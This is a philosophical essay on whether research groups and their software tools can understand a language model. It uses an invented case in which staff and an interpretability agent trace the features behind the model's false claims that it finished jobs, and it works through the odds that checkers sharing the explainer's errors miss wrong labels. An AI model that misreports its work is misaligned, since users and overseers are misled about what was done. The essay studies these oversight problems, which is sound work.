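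Kallestrup doesn't count knowledge of the theorem as group knowledge, because people who work on group theory have no organisation or common plan. He thinks the proof probably gave individual mathematicians enough support to know that the theorem is true. Knowing that a theorem is true takes much less than understanding its proof, since a student can know it by accepting every line on the teacher's word.

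The company has the organisation that the mathematicians lacked, but it is missing two things they had. First, somebody had worked out each part of the proof, whereas no person has worked out how the twelve features interact. Second, a sub-proof ends in an exact statement that other mathematicians can use without knowing how its author reached it. A feature label isn't exact enough to use this way. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" but is labelled "the word 'stop'", someone who builds on the label will go wrong, and the label alone won't show the error.

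Even for the mathematicians, it's unclear who could have vouched that the sub-proofs left no case out, if Habgood-Coote and Tanswell are right that nobody knew how all the parts fitted together. In the invented example, most of what the chair wants to know is about the gaps between the parts, which nobody has examined.

### Whether dependence can do the grasping

Boyd compares deflationary and inflationary accounts of group understanding. On the deflationary account, a group understands if and only if most or all of its members do. On the inflationary account, the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether most or all of them do. He finds problems in both accounts but prefers the inflationary one.

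Lackey's example of the guards illustrates a problem with adding up members' beliefs, and the deflationary account has the same problem. It may be worse for understanding, which involves many connected judgments. A majority could hold each judgment without any member holding them all, and the judgments together might not make sense as an explanation.

Boyd's other objection is that members can understand the same thing on different but compatible grounds. Suppose Ines attributed the false reports to how the model reads impatient customers, and Tomas attributed them to what it does when a file fails to open. Each might be partly right. Both members would then understand the reports, but it would be hard to say which explanation was the group's, and neither member would hold both.

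Boyd calls the inflationary account's difficulty the problem of distributed grasping. Most philosophers agree that understanding involves grasping how things fit together, and it is hard to see how a group could do that if no member does. He proposes that grasping is different for a group and consists of the members' dependence on one another. The ship's crew suggests how this might work. One sailor takes a bearing on a landmark and another plots it on the chart, so the ship's position on the chart depends on both.

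The four researchers depend on one another less closely. Each assumes that the others' parts are correct, but none uses another's findings. Ruth's result bears directly on whether Tomas's interventions could have missed something, but Tomas hasn't asked her for it. So on Boyd's account, too, they probably don't understand the mechanism yet.

Suppose the chair asks them together whether other features would take over from the twelve. Tomas already suspects that several of the twelve do the same job. Ruth says the dictionary misses a lot of activity in the conversations at issue. Karim adds that the agent never ran the model for long with the features suppressed. Together, they could reasonably predict that something else might take over, before running any experiment. That prediction is a good answer to a what-if question, and none of them had enough evidence to make it alone.

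A deflationist could reply that somebody has to put the three reports together, and that this person then understands, as does anyone who follows the explanation. On this view, the group was only the means by which individuals came to understand. I think this reply succeeds when one person can follow the combined explanation, but fails when the explanation is too large for anyone, as the classification proof may be. Boyd's account therefore matters most for large models, which may have no explanation that one person can follow. But a long chain of colleagues might rely on one another and still be unable to answer any new question, so it would be sensible to require that the group can answer such questions too.

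### Endorsing an explanation together

Malfatti's *Understanding phenomena* (2022) offers two test cases and a definition on which someone understands a phenomenon only if they reasonably endorse an adequate and intelligible "epistemic mediator" that accounts for it.

A mediator is what someone uses to understand a phenomenon, such as a theory, a model of the planets, a thought experiment or a map. It can account for something without explaining it. For example, a city map helps people find their way but doesn't show why the roads are twisty. A mediator is adequate if a suitably prepared person can get accurate information from it, even if it isn't literally true, as with many scientific models. It is intelligible to someone who knows how to read it and can reason with it, for example by drawing conclusions that aren't obvious. Someone endorses a mediator if they take it to be a good tool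 for finding out the truth, rather than just accepting it for some purpose, such as using astrology to amuse dinner guests. The endorsement is reasonable if the mediator is better than the alternatives, including those the person should have considered, and fits with what they already think.

Her first case is a panel of experts who must recommend a treatment for COVID-19. They can follow all the rival accounts of the disease but disagree about which is best. Because they need to act quickly, they adopt the account that is everybody's second choice, and it turns out to be right. The panel endorses this account though no expert does, so perhaps the panel understands the disease when its members don't.

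Malfatti sees two weaknesses in this case. The panel may have merely accepted the account, because it came directly from a decision procedure and only indirectly from the evidence. The panel was also lucky, since it could easily have used another procedure and adopted a wrong account. The second weakness also applies to the invented case. If another run of the agent on the same data would have picked a different twelve features, and the committee would have adopted that list just as readily, the committee deserves little credit for having the right list.

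Her second case avoids these problems. A school principal asks the science teachers to run a desk where students can ask about climate change. The teachers read the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports and learn the theory well enough to explain it, apply it and tell a student what difference cycling to school makes. Privately, they all believe the warming is natural and will pass. As a group, they decide to follow the scientific community, and they would use the same theory at another school's event. Malfatti concludes that the group endorses the theory and understands climate change, while none of the teachers does. The group isn't merely lucky to have a good theory, because it follows scientists, who reliably produce good theories.

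The case is clever, but the group adds only commitment. Every teacher finds the theory intelligible, as Malfatti admits in a note. To the objection that this isn't fully collective understanding, she replies that it should be possible to change the story so that the group can do things with the theory that no member can do alone. She also argues that understanding has several requirements, and that if a group meets any one of them only as a group, its understanding is collective in that sense.

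Malfatti's second answer is fair for the teachers, since the group and its members together have everything that's needed. The company is in nearly the opposite position. It endorses the agent's account of the twelve features, because its safety report relies on it. But nobody on the staff can understand the part that would explain how the features work together, and that part may not exist. A group can become committed to an account that its members aren't committed to just by deciding to, but deciding can't make the account intelligible. To apply her view to the company, Malfatti would need her first answer, and she doesn't work out an example of it.

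She might still say that the company has a little understanding, because her definition sets a minimum and a list of features that matter is a crude map. Tomas can draw some conclusions from the list, such as that a version of the model without these features should make fewer false claims, but he can draw them alone.

### When a group is a thinker at all

Delarivière instead holds that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it, such as applying it, explaining it in other words and answering what-if questions. He sees no use in appealing to a private mental event behind these abilities, since nobody can observe it and people judge one another's understanding by what they can do. Distributed grasping isn't a problem for him, because he doesn't require grasping in addition to the abilities, but he does have to say when abilities belong to a group and not just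 to some of its members.

His answer adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of what makes something an agent. Suppose people can explain or predict what a thing does by treating it as if it had beliefs, aims and ways of solving problems. Then, for Delarivière, it is an epistemic agent, whatever it is made of. He compares three imaginary groups that do equally well in the same carefully designed exam:

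- In the Composite Class, people picked at random, some of them experts, each add their own answers.
- In the Summative Class, the members write down whatever all or most of them agree on, and take care to be consistent.
- On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant does the job of one neuron, so that the planet as a whole works like an expert's brain and writes the exam with enormous hands.

Treating the Composite Class as one thinker isn't useful, because its answers aren't coherent. The Summative Class does give coherent answers, but saying that it believes something is only shorthand for saying that most members do. On the Expert Planet, no inhabitant's beliefs about the subject explain the answers, so only the planet can be the thinker. Delarivière calls a group's properties emergent when they can't be straightforwardly translated into properties of its members. Emergence comes in degrees.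 If one member says that 3 + 2 is 4, another says 6, and the group takes the average, the group's answer is one that neither gave, but it is easy to see where it came from. Delarivière thinks the beliefs of Gilbert's committees are similarly easy to translate into the members' commitments.

The safety report is much like the exam of the Composite Class, because each section, such as Ines's or Ruth's, shows what its writer thinks. To predict how the four would answer a new question about labels, you would ask Ines. No section covers the chair's question about what the model does when a customer asks to see the work, so the four as a group have no answer to it.

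The whole pipeline, software included, comes closer to being emergent. No member of staff worked out anything equivalent to the claim that these twelve features matter, which came from a very large number of small operations. But Delarivière requires more than complexity. The pipeline would also have to behave like one thinker, for example by answering new questions in ways that fit its earlier answers. As the company has set it up, the pipeline stops once it has delivered its report.

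### Whether information flows both ways

Orestis Palermos has a stricter test for when people form a single thinking system. Simion and colleagues explain it with an example from research on couples' memory. Asked where he and his wife Lulu bought a stuffed goose, Rudy remembers that it was in British Columbia, she remembers a lake, he adds that there were fruit stands, and she comes up with the town, Peachland. Each remark prompts the next. Palermos draws on the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which two systems that continuously affect each other form a larger one. For him, a group thinks as a group when information passes back and forth between its members like this, not when it is only handed from one member to the next.

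Most of the pipeline runs one way. Activations go to the explainer, labels to the scorer, features to the agent, its write-up to the researchers and their findings to the committee. Ines's findings don't change what the agent does. *Group Inquiry* (Habgood-Coote, 2022) uses conversation as an analogy for how groups divide up an inquiry. By that analogy, the four researchers are like people who have each spoken once without getting a reply.

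Most of the loops are inside the software, in agents such as SAGE and HyVE. By Palermos's test, the best candidate for a thinking system in the invented case may therefore be the agent together with the model it is studying, which would be an odd research group. The company could create a loop that included people. When the researchers discuss whether other features would take over, Ruth could tell the agent where the dictionary fits badly, the agent could search there, Tomas could test what it found, and the results could change what Ruth measured next.

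Simion and colleagues object that two-way exchange is too strict a condition for membership. A laboratory head who knows the group's result but never mentions it to anyone takes part in no exchange, yet she surely belongs to the group that knows it. They also think Palermos confuses how a group forms a belief with what it is for the group to have one. Your eyes help form your beliefs but don't hold them. Similarly, a pipeline may play a large part in forming a company's view without being part of what holds it.

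Simion and colleagues argue that Bird's account has the opposite fault. If everyone who helps towards the shared goal is a member, then the person who delivers the scientists' post is part of the group that knows the result. They keep Bird's condition and add that a member must contribute cognitively, by believing or accepting what the group believes, or something on which the group's belief rests, or by having a high enough degree of confidence in it. They also hold that a group is an epistemic agent only if it has the function of generating knowledge. On their account, a group has this function because it has generated knowledge before and this helps to explain why it still exists.

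These three tests give different answers about who belongs to the group that believes the false reports depend on the twelve features.

| | Bird: helps towards the shared goal | Palermos: exchanges information both ways | Simion and colleagues: holds a belief on which the group's belief rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Not as things stand | Yes |
| The technician who keeps the servers running | Yes | No | No |
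| The model that wrote the labels | Yes, if software can have a part in the goal | No | Only if it can believe or accept things |
| The interpretability agent | Yes, on the same condition | With the company's model, but not with the researchers | Only if it can believe or accept things |

### A language model as a member

Kallestrup excludes language models because he restricts his discussion to groups of human beings, but one of his arguments might also exclude software. He argues that a library committee is more than a collection of people because its members fill connected roles, intend to do their part and intend to act together. Stuart thinks that programs have no intentions, and if he is right, the agent is a tool that the group uses. On Delarivière's view, the agent counts as a thinker if treating it as having beliefs and aims helps to predict what it does. This often works well for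 an agent that drops a hypothesis when an experiment goes against it, so his view gives no reason to accept the four researchers as thinkers and refuse the agent.

Simion and colleagues' condition is the hardest to apply. A scorer that gives a probability that a feature is active on a passage has something like a degree of confidence, and the company's trust in the label depends partly on that probability. Whether this counts as confidence in Simion and colleagues' sense depends on what one thinks a belief is.

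Suppose the agent does count as a member. On the simple deflationary account, this changes nothing, because one member in five is not most of the group. Kallestrup's amended version requires members with authority to decide, and the agent has no such authority. On inflationary accounts, the agent's membership could matter a great deal. The agent may have grasped something about how the twelve features work together, and if the researchers could question it and build on its answers, the group might explain things that none of the people could explain alone.

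But the run that did the work is over. Kallestrup's account of groups suggests a way around this, because he takes a group to consist of roles that different individuals can fill at different times. When a squash club's treasurer leaves, the role remains and a new treasurer takes over the books. A new run of the agent could likewise fill the old run's role, but it would first have to work through the old run's records.

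## Whether tools can be part of a person's understanding

Even if the agent is only a tool, it may affect who understands the company's model, because some philosophers think a tool can be part of its user's mind. On this view, Tomas might understand the model when he has the feature dictionary open and the agent ready, but not without them. This would be extended understanding, which consists partly of tools or records outside the person's head. It would still belong to Tomas, but both his brain and the software would be part of it.

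### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to place it. Clark and Chalmers think that if a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking. The button does the same work outside her skull, and excluding it for that reason assumes that the mind stops at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

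"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that if part of the world does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

The Tetris case concerns a process, but Clark and Chalmers also claim that a belief can lie partly outside the body. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They think it is pointless to say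 that Otto only believed that the address was in the notebook, since the notebook would then have to appear in the explanation of nearly everything he does. They compare this to explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

"The Extended Mind" argues that the obvious differences between Otto, who relies on a notebook, and Inga, who relies on her memory, are shallow. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. Otto has to look at the entry, but a person whose memories appeared before her eyes as text would still have memories.

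Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when the information in it would be relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They aren't sure the fourth condition is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. In a later book, Clark gave only three conditions, quoted in a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology* (*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, 2018). The resource must be reliably available and typically used, the person must more or less automatically endorse what it provides, and the information must be easy to get when needed.

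### Part of the mind or only a support

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, prefers a more modest view, which he calls embedded cognition. On this view, people rely heavily on their surroundings, and in unexpected ways, but their thinking happens inside them. If your best friend is the only other person in a room, you don't need a detailed mental picture of her to find her, because you can look for signs of life. The otherwise empty room saves you mental work, but it isn't part of your mind.

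Rupert also argues that although we can't fully understand how people think without studying the things they use, it doesn't follow that those things are part of their thinking. Historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

He then argues that the first three of Otto's four features are too easy to satisfy. Anyone with a phone can call directory assistance, get a listed number within a minute and believe what the operator tells them. If that were enough for belief, Otto would already have a correct belief about the phone number of every listed person in the country, which is absurd. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat, because the mind could end up including everything a person uses.

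The fourth feature would exclude the directory, since Otto never consciously endorsed its numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head. If an entry counts only because Otto once endorsed it, the boundary between Otto and the world matters after all, and it is more natural to say that he uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of him. Rupert considers a weaker requirement, suggested by the philosopher William Lycan, that the person must have caused the record to exist. Rupert objects that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke and have no idea what is in it. The company got its million feature labels in much the same way.

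Rupert also objects that notebooks and memories work too differently for a science of the mind to treat them as one kind of thing. For example, people in a conversation keep track of what everyone has already said. Someone who did this on paper, leafing through the pages before each reply, could not hold a normal conversation.

### From remembering to grasping

Even if a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs, it may not be able to hold any of their understanding. A notebook full of true statements about aircraft is little use to someone who can't see how the statements fit together. But Toon (2015), in *Where is the understanding?*, argues that seeing how things fit together can happen partly on paper.

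His example is Barbara, an aeronautical engineer whose friend Tom asks her about Dutch roll, an oscillation in which a plane swings from side to side as it tilts. The equations fill a page of lecture notes. Barbara remembers the principles and the facts about the plane, but she can't connect them in her head. So she writes down simplified equations, perhaps crossing out terms that are too small to matter. She sketches a tilted plane, draws arrows to show how it will move, and then sketches its next position. In this way she sees how a crosswind can turn the plane's nose to the left, which gives the right wing more lift and makes the plane roll to the left.

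Toon thinks we would readily say that Barbara understands Dutch roll. Pen and paper are part of how she understands it, just as they are part of how most people multiply 567 by 843. He concludes that a person can get from an explanation to understanding by learning to work with equations and diagrams in the right way, without taking the explanation into their head. People disagree about whether Otto believes what is in his notebook, but Toon expects them to agree that Barbara understands, which makes understanding a better test case than belief. A follower of Rupert could still say that only the part inside Barbara's head is thinking, and that her understanding is a mixture of thinking and other things. Toon doesn't claim to refute this, but he points out that on either view, studying Barbara's understanding requires studying the paper too.

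Toon answers several objections. One is that someone who has to scribble doesn't really understand. He replies that we don't say people can't do arithmetic because they need paper, and that by this standard scientists would understand much less than we think. Another is that Barbara is just following a procedure by rote, but if Tom asks what would happen with swept-back wings, she can work that out on paper too. A third is that the understanding is all in her head by the time she finishes, and that she needed the paper only to get there, like the oxygen in the room. Toon sees no reason to assume that the diagrams get copied into her head. Even if the feeling of understanding is inside her, he doesn't think that understanding is a feeling. He admits that Barbara is invented, and that only empirical research can show whether scientists really work like this.

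The hardest objection is that it is unclear where to stop counting outside resources as part of a person's understanding. Suppose Tom has the web address of an online aeronautics course that covers Dutch roll, a type of aircraft motion. Given enough time, he could work through all the relevant information. Toon agrees that Tom doesn't understand Dutch roll. He says that Tom is unlikely to find the information easy to access or to accept it automatically, and that we hesitate to credit people with understanding if they answer very slowly or uncertainly.

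Both reasons depend on Tom being slow. With a reliable language model on his phone, he could read out a correct explanation within seconds and trust it completely. If Barbara asked about swept-back wings, he could type in her question and read out the reply. He would then pass Toon's tests, though he might have no more idea than before of how a crosswind can tilt a plane. Toon calls these considerations rough and ready, so the example doesn't refute him, but his account needs something more to distinguish Tom from Barbara.

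Taking Barbara's pen and paper would not let someone else answer questions about Dutch roll, but anyone who took Tom's phone could give the same answers he did. Barbara uses the paper to work out her answers, while Tom only speaks his aloud.

Delarivière's test counts a group as a thinker if treating it as one helps to predict its behaviour. If the test also applies to people and their tools, it gives a similar result. Treating Barbara and her sketches as one thinker helps to predict what she will say about an unfamiliar plane, whereas thinking about the language model is enough to predict what Tom will say. The subject that understands would then include the sketches in Barbara's case, and would leave Tom out in his.

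### Three tools on Tomas's desk

Tomas has three tools. The first is a searchable database of the company's million feature labels. The second is a circuit-tracing interface that, like Circuit Tracer, maps the features active on a prompt. Suppose this interface also lets him suppress a feature and see what changes. The third is the interpretability agent, which answers his questions in ordinary language.

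Besides Clark's conditions, the two-way test that Palermos uses for groups is also relevant. Palermos (2011), in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, applies it to people and their tools. His example is Travis, who is blind and wears a small camera on his sunglasses. A device turns the camera's images into touch on his tongue, and after five years of practice he can find a chair and sit on it. What Travis feels and how he moves his head continuously affect each other, so Palermos counts the device as part of Travis's thinking. He also argues that the device deserves much of the credit for Travis's success, because a beginner with a working device will eventually learn to use it, but an expert with a faulty one will get things right only by luck.

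| Condition | Label database | Circuit-tracing interface | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably available and typically used | Yes, if he looks up every feature he comes across | Only when he is studying a particular prompt | Yes, while the company keeps it running |
| Easily accessed | Yes, in seconds | Partly, because a map may have too many points to read | Yes, in ordinary language |
| Automatically endorsed | Probably, because reading a label is much quicker than checking it | Less likely, because he can suppress a feature and see whether the map was right | If he lets himself |
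| Consciously endorsed in the past | No, apart from the few he has checked | No, because each map is new | No, because each answer is new |
| Two-way interaction | Hardly any, because looking up a label doesn't change it | Yes, because each result affects what he tries next | Yes, if he asks follow-up questions |

The database does best on Clark's three conditions, but this is more a reason to doubt the conditions than to count the database as part of Tomas's understanding. If they were right, Tomas would believe hundreds of thousands of labels that neither he nor anyone else at the company has read, many of them wrong. If a newer explainer model rewrote the labels while he slept, his beliefs would change too. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar question, whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has tampered with, and leave it open.

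Counting the database as part of people's knowledge would also make them responsible for more than seems fair. According to NDPR, Carter, Clark and Palermos point out that not knowing something often excuses a person. If a phone and its search engine are part of what its owner knows, the owner has fewer excuses and more obligations. Likewise, the chair of the release committee couldn't plead ignorance of any worrying label in the database if it were part of what she knew. Tomas also couldn't understand how the twelve features interact just by believing all the labels.

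Of the three, the interface is most like Barbara's paper. Tomas can't hold the map in his head, but on Toon's account he doesn't need to. If he can use the map to work out whether other features would take over when he suppresses the twelve, he is doing what Barbara does when she works out the effect of swept-back wings.

But Barbara drew her own diagrams from principles she had learned, so every arrow reflects a judgment she made. Software draws the arrows on Tomas's map, and they describe only the substitute network. He could predict the substitute's behavior very well and still be wrong about the company's model. To check, he would have to make some of the same changes in the company's model and compare the results.

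If the interface is part of Tomas's understanding, the committee should let him use it when they question him. Kenneth Aizawa's example of two students, described in NDPR, seems to count against this. Opie studies hard, while Otis never comes to class and secretly brings notecards to the exam. Both score 92. Otis argues that his cards meet Clark's conditions and are no different from the calculators everyone was allowed to use, but the professor fails him. Aizawa concludes that having a cognitive capacity takes more than easy access to trusted information. NDPR suggests in reply that credit may work differently in education. The committee wants correct answers about the model, not a grade for Tomas, so it has no reason to take his tools away, though it has a reason to ask questions whose answers he can't look up.

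### Whether the agent is a notebook or a witness

Clark and Chalmers's original argument isn't limited to objects. They think that one partner in a very interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a favourite waiter might hold someone's beliefs about their favourite meals. They also mention secretaries, accountants and collaborators. The main requirements are a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. NDPR's reviewer finds it much more plausible that a mind could extend to other people than to objects. So the agent's ability to hold a conversation doesn't rule it out as part of a person's understanding.

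However, Otto wrote his notebook himself, and its entry about the museum will be the same tomorrow. The agent composes an answer when Tomas asks, and might answer differently if he reworded the question. Its answers may also rest on experiments he has never seen. People normally treat such an answer as testimony, and consider whether the witness was well placed to know and whether other evidence agrees. The agent is more like Rupert's directory operator than Otto's notebook, except that the operator reads from a list that is mostly correct.

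The comparison also depends on what Tomas uses the agent for. If he uses it to store and retrieve the results of his own experiments, it works much like a notebook. If he asks it to suppress two particular features and show him the output, he chose the test and can see the result, so it works more like Barbara's paper. If he asks why the model claims to have finished jobs that it hasn't, the agent makes the connections and he receives a conclusion, as Tom does from his phone. He might do all three in one afternoon without noticing when he switched.

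### Relying on a tool and checking it

Clark himself later described a difficulty for the idea that tools can extend what a person knows. Many philosophers think that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person reached it through some ability of their own. *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) makes a comparison with a darts player whose intelligent darts can hit any target. She hits the bullseye every time but lacks the skill we thought she had. Duncan Pritchard's example is Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading, so Temp's beliefs are always true, but he deserves no credit for them.

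Pritchard thinks that Otto passes this test, because he noticed that his memory was failing and sensibly decided to use a notebook. Clark objects that he and Chalmers deliberately left this out of the story. People don't usually examine their memory before relying on it. The more attention Otto pays to whether his notebook is reliable, the more it looks like equipment he is using and the less like part of him. But if he pays it no attention, it's hard to see how he can take credit for getting things right, so it seems he can't have both an extended mind and knowledge.

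Palermos has proposed a weaker requirement, which Clark discusses. A person needs no positive reason to trust a tool and can trust it by default until something goes wrong, provided it is connected well enough to her other abilities that she would notice the problem and respond. Clark thinks even this asks too much if it means she must become consciously aware of the problem.

Clark's own solution is that the brain can do the checking without the person's awareness. He relies on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and estimates how reliable each source is, so it gives less weight to sight in fog, for example. He imagines a second Temp, whose helper takes every Wednesday off, which makes the thermometer misleading that day. In time she stops attending to the thermometer on Wednesdays, without ever realising it. Clark counts this as good epistemic practice.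 He thinks Otto's brain could treat his notebook in the same way, which would let Otto use it without thinking and still know what is in it.

This solution requires the person to experience the consequences of errors. The second Temp's brain can learn about Wednesdays because the readings keep turning out wrong. When Ines reads a label that is too broad, she finds it plausible and moves on, so her brain gets no sign of the error. Palermos's requirement is also hard to meet, because she has few other beliefs about that feature that could conflict with the label. Tomas is better off with the interface, because he can predict what will happen when he suppresses a feature and find out at once whether he was right.

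Unconscious caution is also hard to share. If Ines had learned to pay less attention to a certain kind of label without realising it, the safety report wouldn't mention her doubts, and the committee couldn't take them into account.

Isaac Record and Boaz Miller question Clark's trust condition, which requires automatic endorsement. According to NDPR, they argue that drivers who navigate by smartphone have a responsibility to check the directions, as people do with most technology when much is at stake, so the phone fails the condition. They conclude that philosophers should drop the condition and reconsider the extended mind.

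Otto benefits from trusting his notebook's entries automatically, because he would never reach the museum if he stopped to doubt each one. The same habit would be a serious fault in Karim, who is auditing the agent. If he trusted the agent's write-up as he trusts his own memory, the agent might meet Clark's conditions for being part of his mind, but he would no longer be auditing it. He can still search the record with a program he never thinks about, as long as he isn't auditing that program.

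According to NDPR, J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup argue that a person must also endorse the tool's reliability in a way that is reliable and not circular. Otto can't meet this condition, because using the notebook to confirm its own reliability would be circular, and his memory is too poor to confirm it. Carter and Kallestrup consider two ways out and reject both. The NDPR review responds that circularity is a problem for most theories of knowledge, so it may not be a special objection to extended minds.

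At the company, asking the agent whether its write-up is reliable would be circular in the same way. Ines can do better with the labels by comparing them with the passages that activate each feature, though only for a small share of the million. Tomas could get independent evidence by testing the agent on the small networks that Khan and colleagues used, but Gemini's results suggest that success there may not carry over to a real model.

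Tomas can both scrutinise a tool and use it fluently if he does them at different times. Clark accepts that a real Otto would probably begin by thinking about his notebook, as long as he doesn't do so forever. Tomas could spend a month writing down what he expects before each test with the interface. Once he was usually right, he could stop thinking about the interface and concentrate on the model. He would need to go back to checking whenever the company retrained the model or the dictionary, because what he had learned about the interface might no longer hold. In between, he would find it hard to notice if the interface began to go wrong, so it would help if a colleague who didn't use it every day tested it from time to time.

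## How errors pass through a chain of explainers and checkers

Wrong labels will mislead whoever is best placed to understand the company's model. The safety report depends on twelve labels. An explainer wrote each one, a scorer tested it, and Ines compared it with passages that activate the feature. If the explainer makes a mistake, it reaches the chair unless the scorer or Ines catches it, so she needs some idea of how likely a mistake is to get past them.

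### The arithmetic for twelve labels

As an invented example, suppose the explainer labels twelve features and gets each label right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve labels are right is then 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

A checker that finds and corrects 80% of the errors, whatever kind they are, fixes 8 of the 10 wrong labels in every 100 and leaves 2 wrong. Each label is then right with probability 0.98, and the chance that all twelve are right rises to about 0.78.

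But the checker may be a language model trained on much the same text as the explainer. Suppose it would make 60% of the explainer's errors itself and never catches those, but still corrects 80% of the rest. Of the 10 wrong labels, it misses 6 and corrects 3.2 of the other 4. That leaves 6.8 wrong labels in every 100, and the chance falls to 0.43.

| Checker | Errors caught, per 100 labels | Errors left | Chance that all twelve are right |
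|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0.90¹² ≈ 0.28 |
| Independent, catches 80% of errors | 8 | 2 | 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78 |
| Shares 60% of the explainer's errors, catches 80% of the rest | 3.2 | 6.8 | 0.932¹² ≈ 0.43 |
| Many checkers that all share the same 60%, and together catch all the rest | 4 | 6 | 0.94¹² ≈ 0.48 |
| Independent, catches only 50% of errors | 5 | 5 | 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 |

In the last two rows, a mediocre checker whose errors are independent of the explainer's does better than any number of excellent checkers that share a blind spot.

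The table assumes that checkers never replace a correct label with a wrong one. If the independent checker in the second row also wrongly rewrote 2% of the correct labels, the chance that all twelve labels are right would drop from 0.78 to 0.63. The table also assumes that the explainer's mistakes are independent, which may make the chance look lower than it is. The mistakes probably cluster, for instance because the explainer does badly on every feature that depends on a long context. If the twelve labels were either all right or all wrong, the chance that they are all right would be 0.9 without any checker, though the expected number of wrong labels would still be 1.2.

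### What a random sample can show

Ines could test the dictionary by checking 300 labels drawn at random. Suppose she finds no errors. If 1% of all labels were wrong, this would happen only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. The dictionary could still contain 10,000 wrong labels. The estimate also covers only errors she can detect, and if she reads only activating passages, she will miss labels that are too broad.

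The sample has a 0.03% chance of including any given feature, and about a 0.36% chance of including even one of the twelve. So Ines's conclusions about the twelve depend on assuming that they resemble the other features. If they do, the chance that all twelve explanations are right is at least 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89.

But the agent didn't draw the twelve at random. Suppose it searched the labels for mentions of finished work. If 100 features respond to finished work and are labeled correctly, and one in 500 of the 10,000 wrong labels also mentions it, the search returns 120 labels, of which 20 are wrong. That is an error rate of one in six, compared with 1% for the whole dictionary.

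Choosing features by their effect on the network can cause the same problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models. In the middle layers, a few activations are so large that 70–99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild that direction in many ways, and each training run produces a different set of features for it. Suppressing any of these features does a lot of damage, so they top any ranking by importance. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

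The labels of the important features were also worse. Delisle and Tan had one language model label GPT-2's features and another predict from each label which passages would activate the feature. The predictions averaged an AUROC of 0.47 for the 100 most important features, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.75 for 100 random ones. A random sample of labels would not have revealed this. In Llama-3.1-8B the two groups scored about the same (0.84 and 0.82), so the problem doesn't affect every model, and the company would have to test for it in its own.

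The scores of the twelve features are hard to check because a single feature's score can change a lot from one run to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, then repeated the scoring with one thing changed: the body of text, the random draw of passages from it, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, which is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time and around 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. For detection, which they found to be the most stable of four kinds of score, the share was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other when only the draw of passages changed. For three of the four kinds, the ten best features on one draw overlapped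 with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

None of this showed in the averages. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. The company could truthfully report a steady average for its million labels even if the twelve scores in its safety report were mostly luck. It could cheaply fix this by rescoring those twelve on many new samples, but an average over all the features wouldn't show that it needed to.

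### Whether checkers repeat the explainer's mistakes

Nobody knows what share of errors the company's explainer and scorer have in common. Several studies have found that language models' errors overlap heavily on other tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although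 the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A company that used one to check the other could mistakenly think the check was independent.

Some models also graded others without an answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it would have got wrong. A weak scorer could reject an explainer's good labels for the same reason.

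Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they are independent, they will both be right on 64% of questions and will pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they in fact agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

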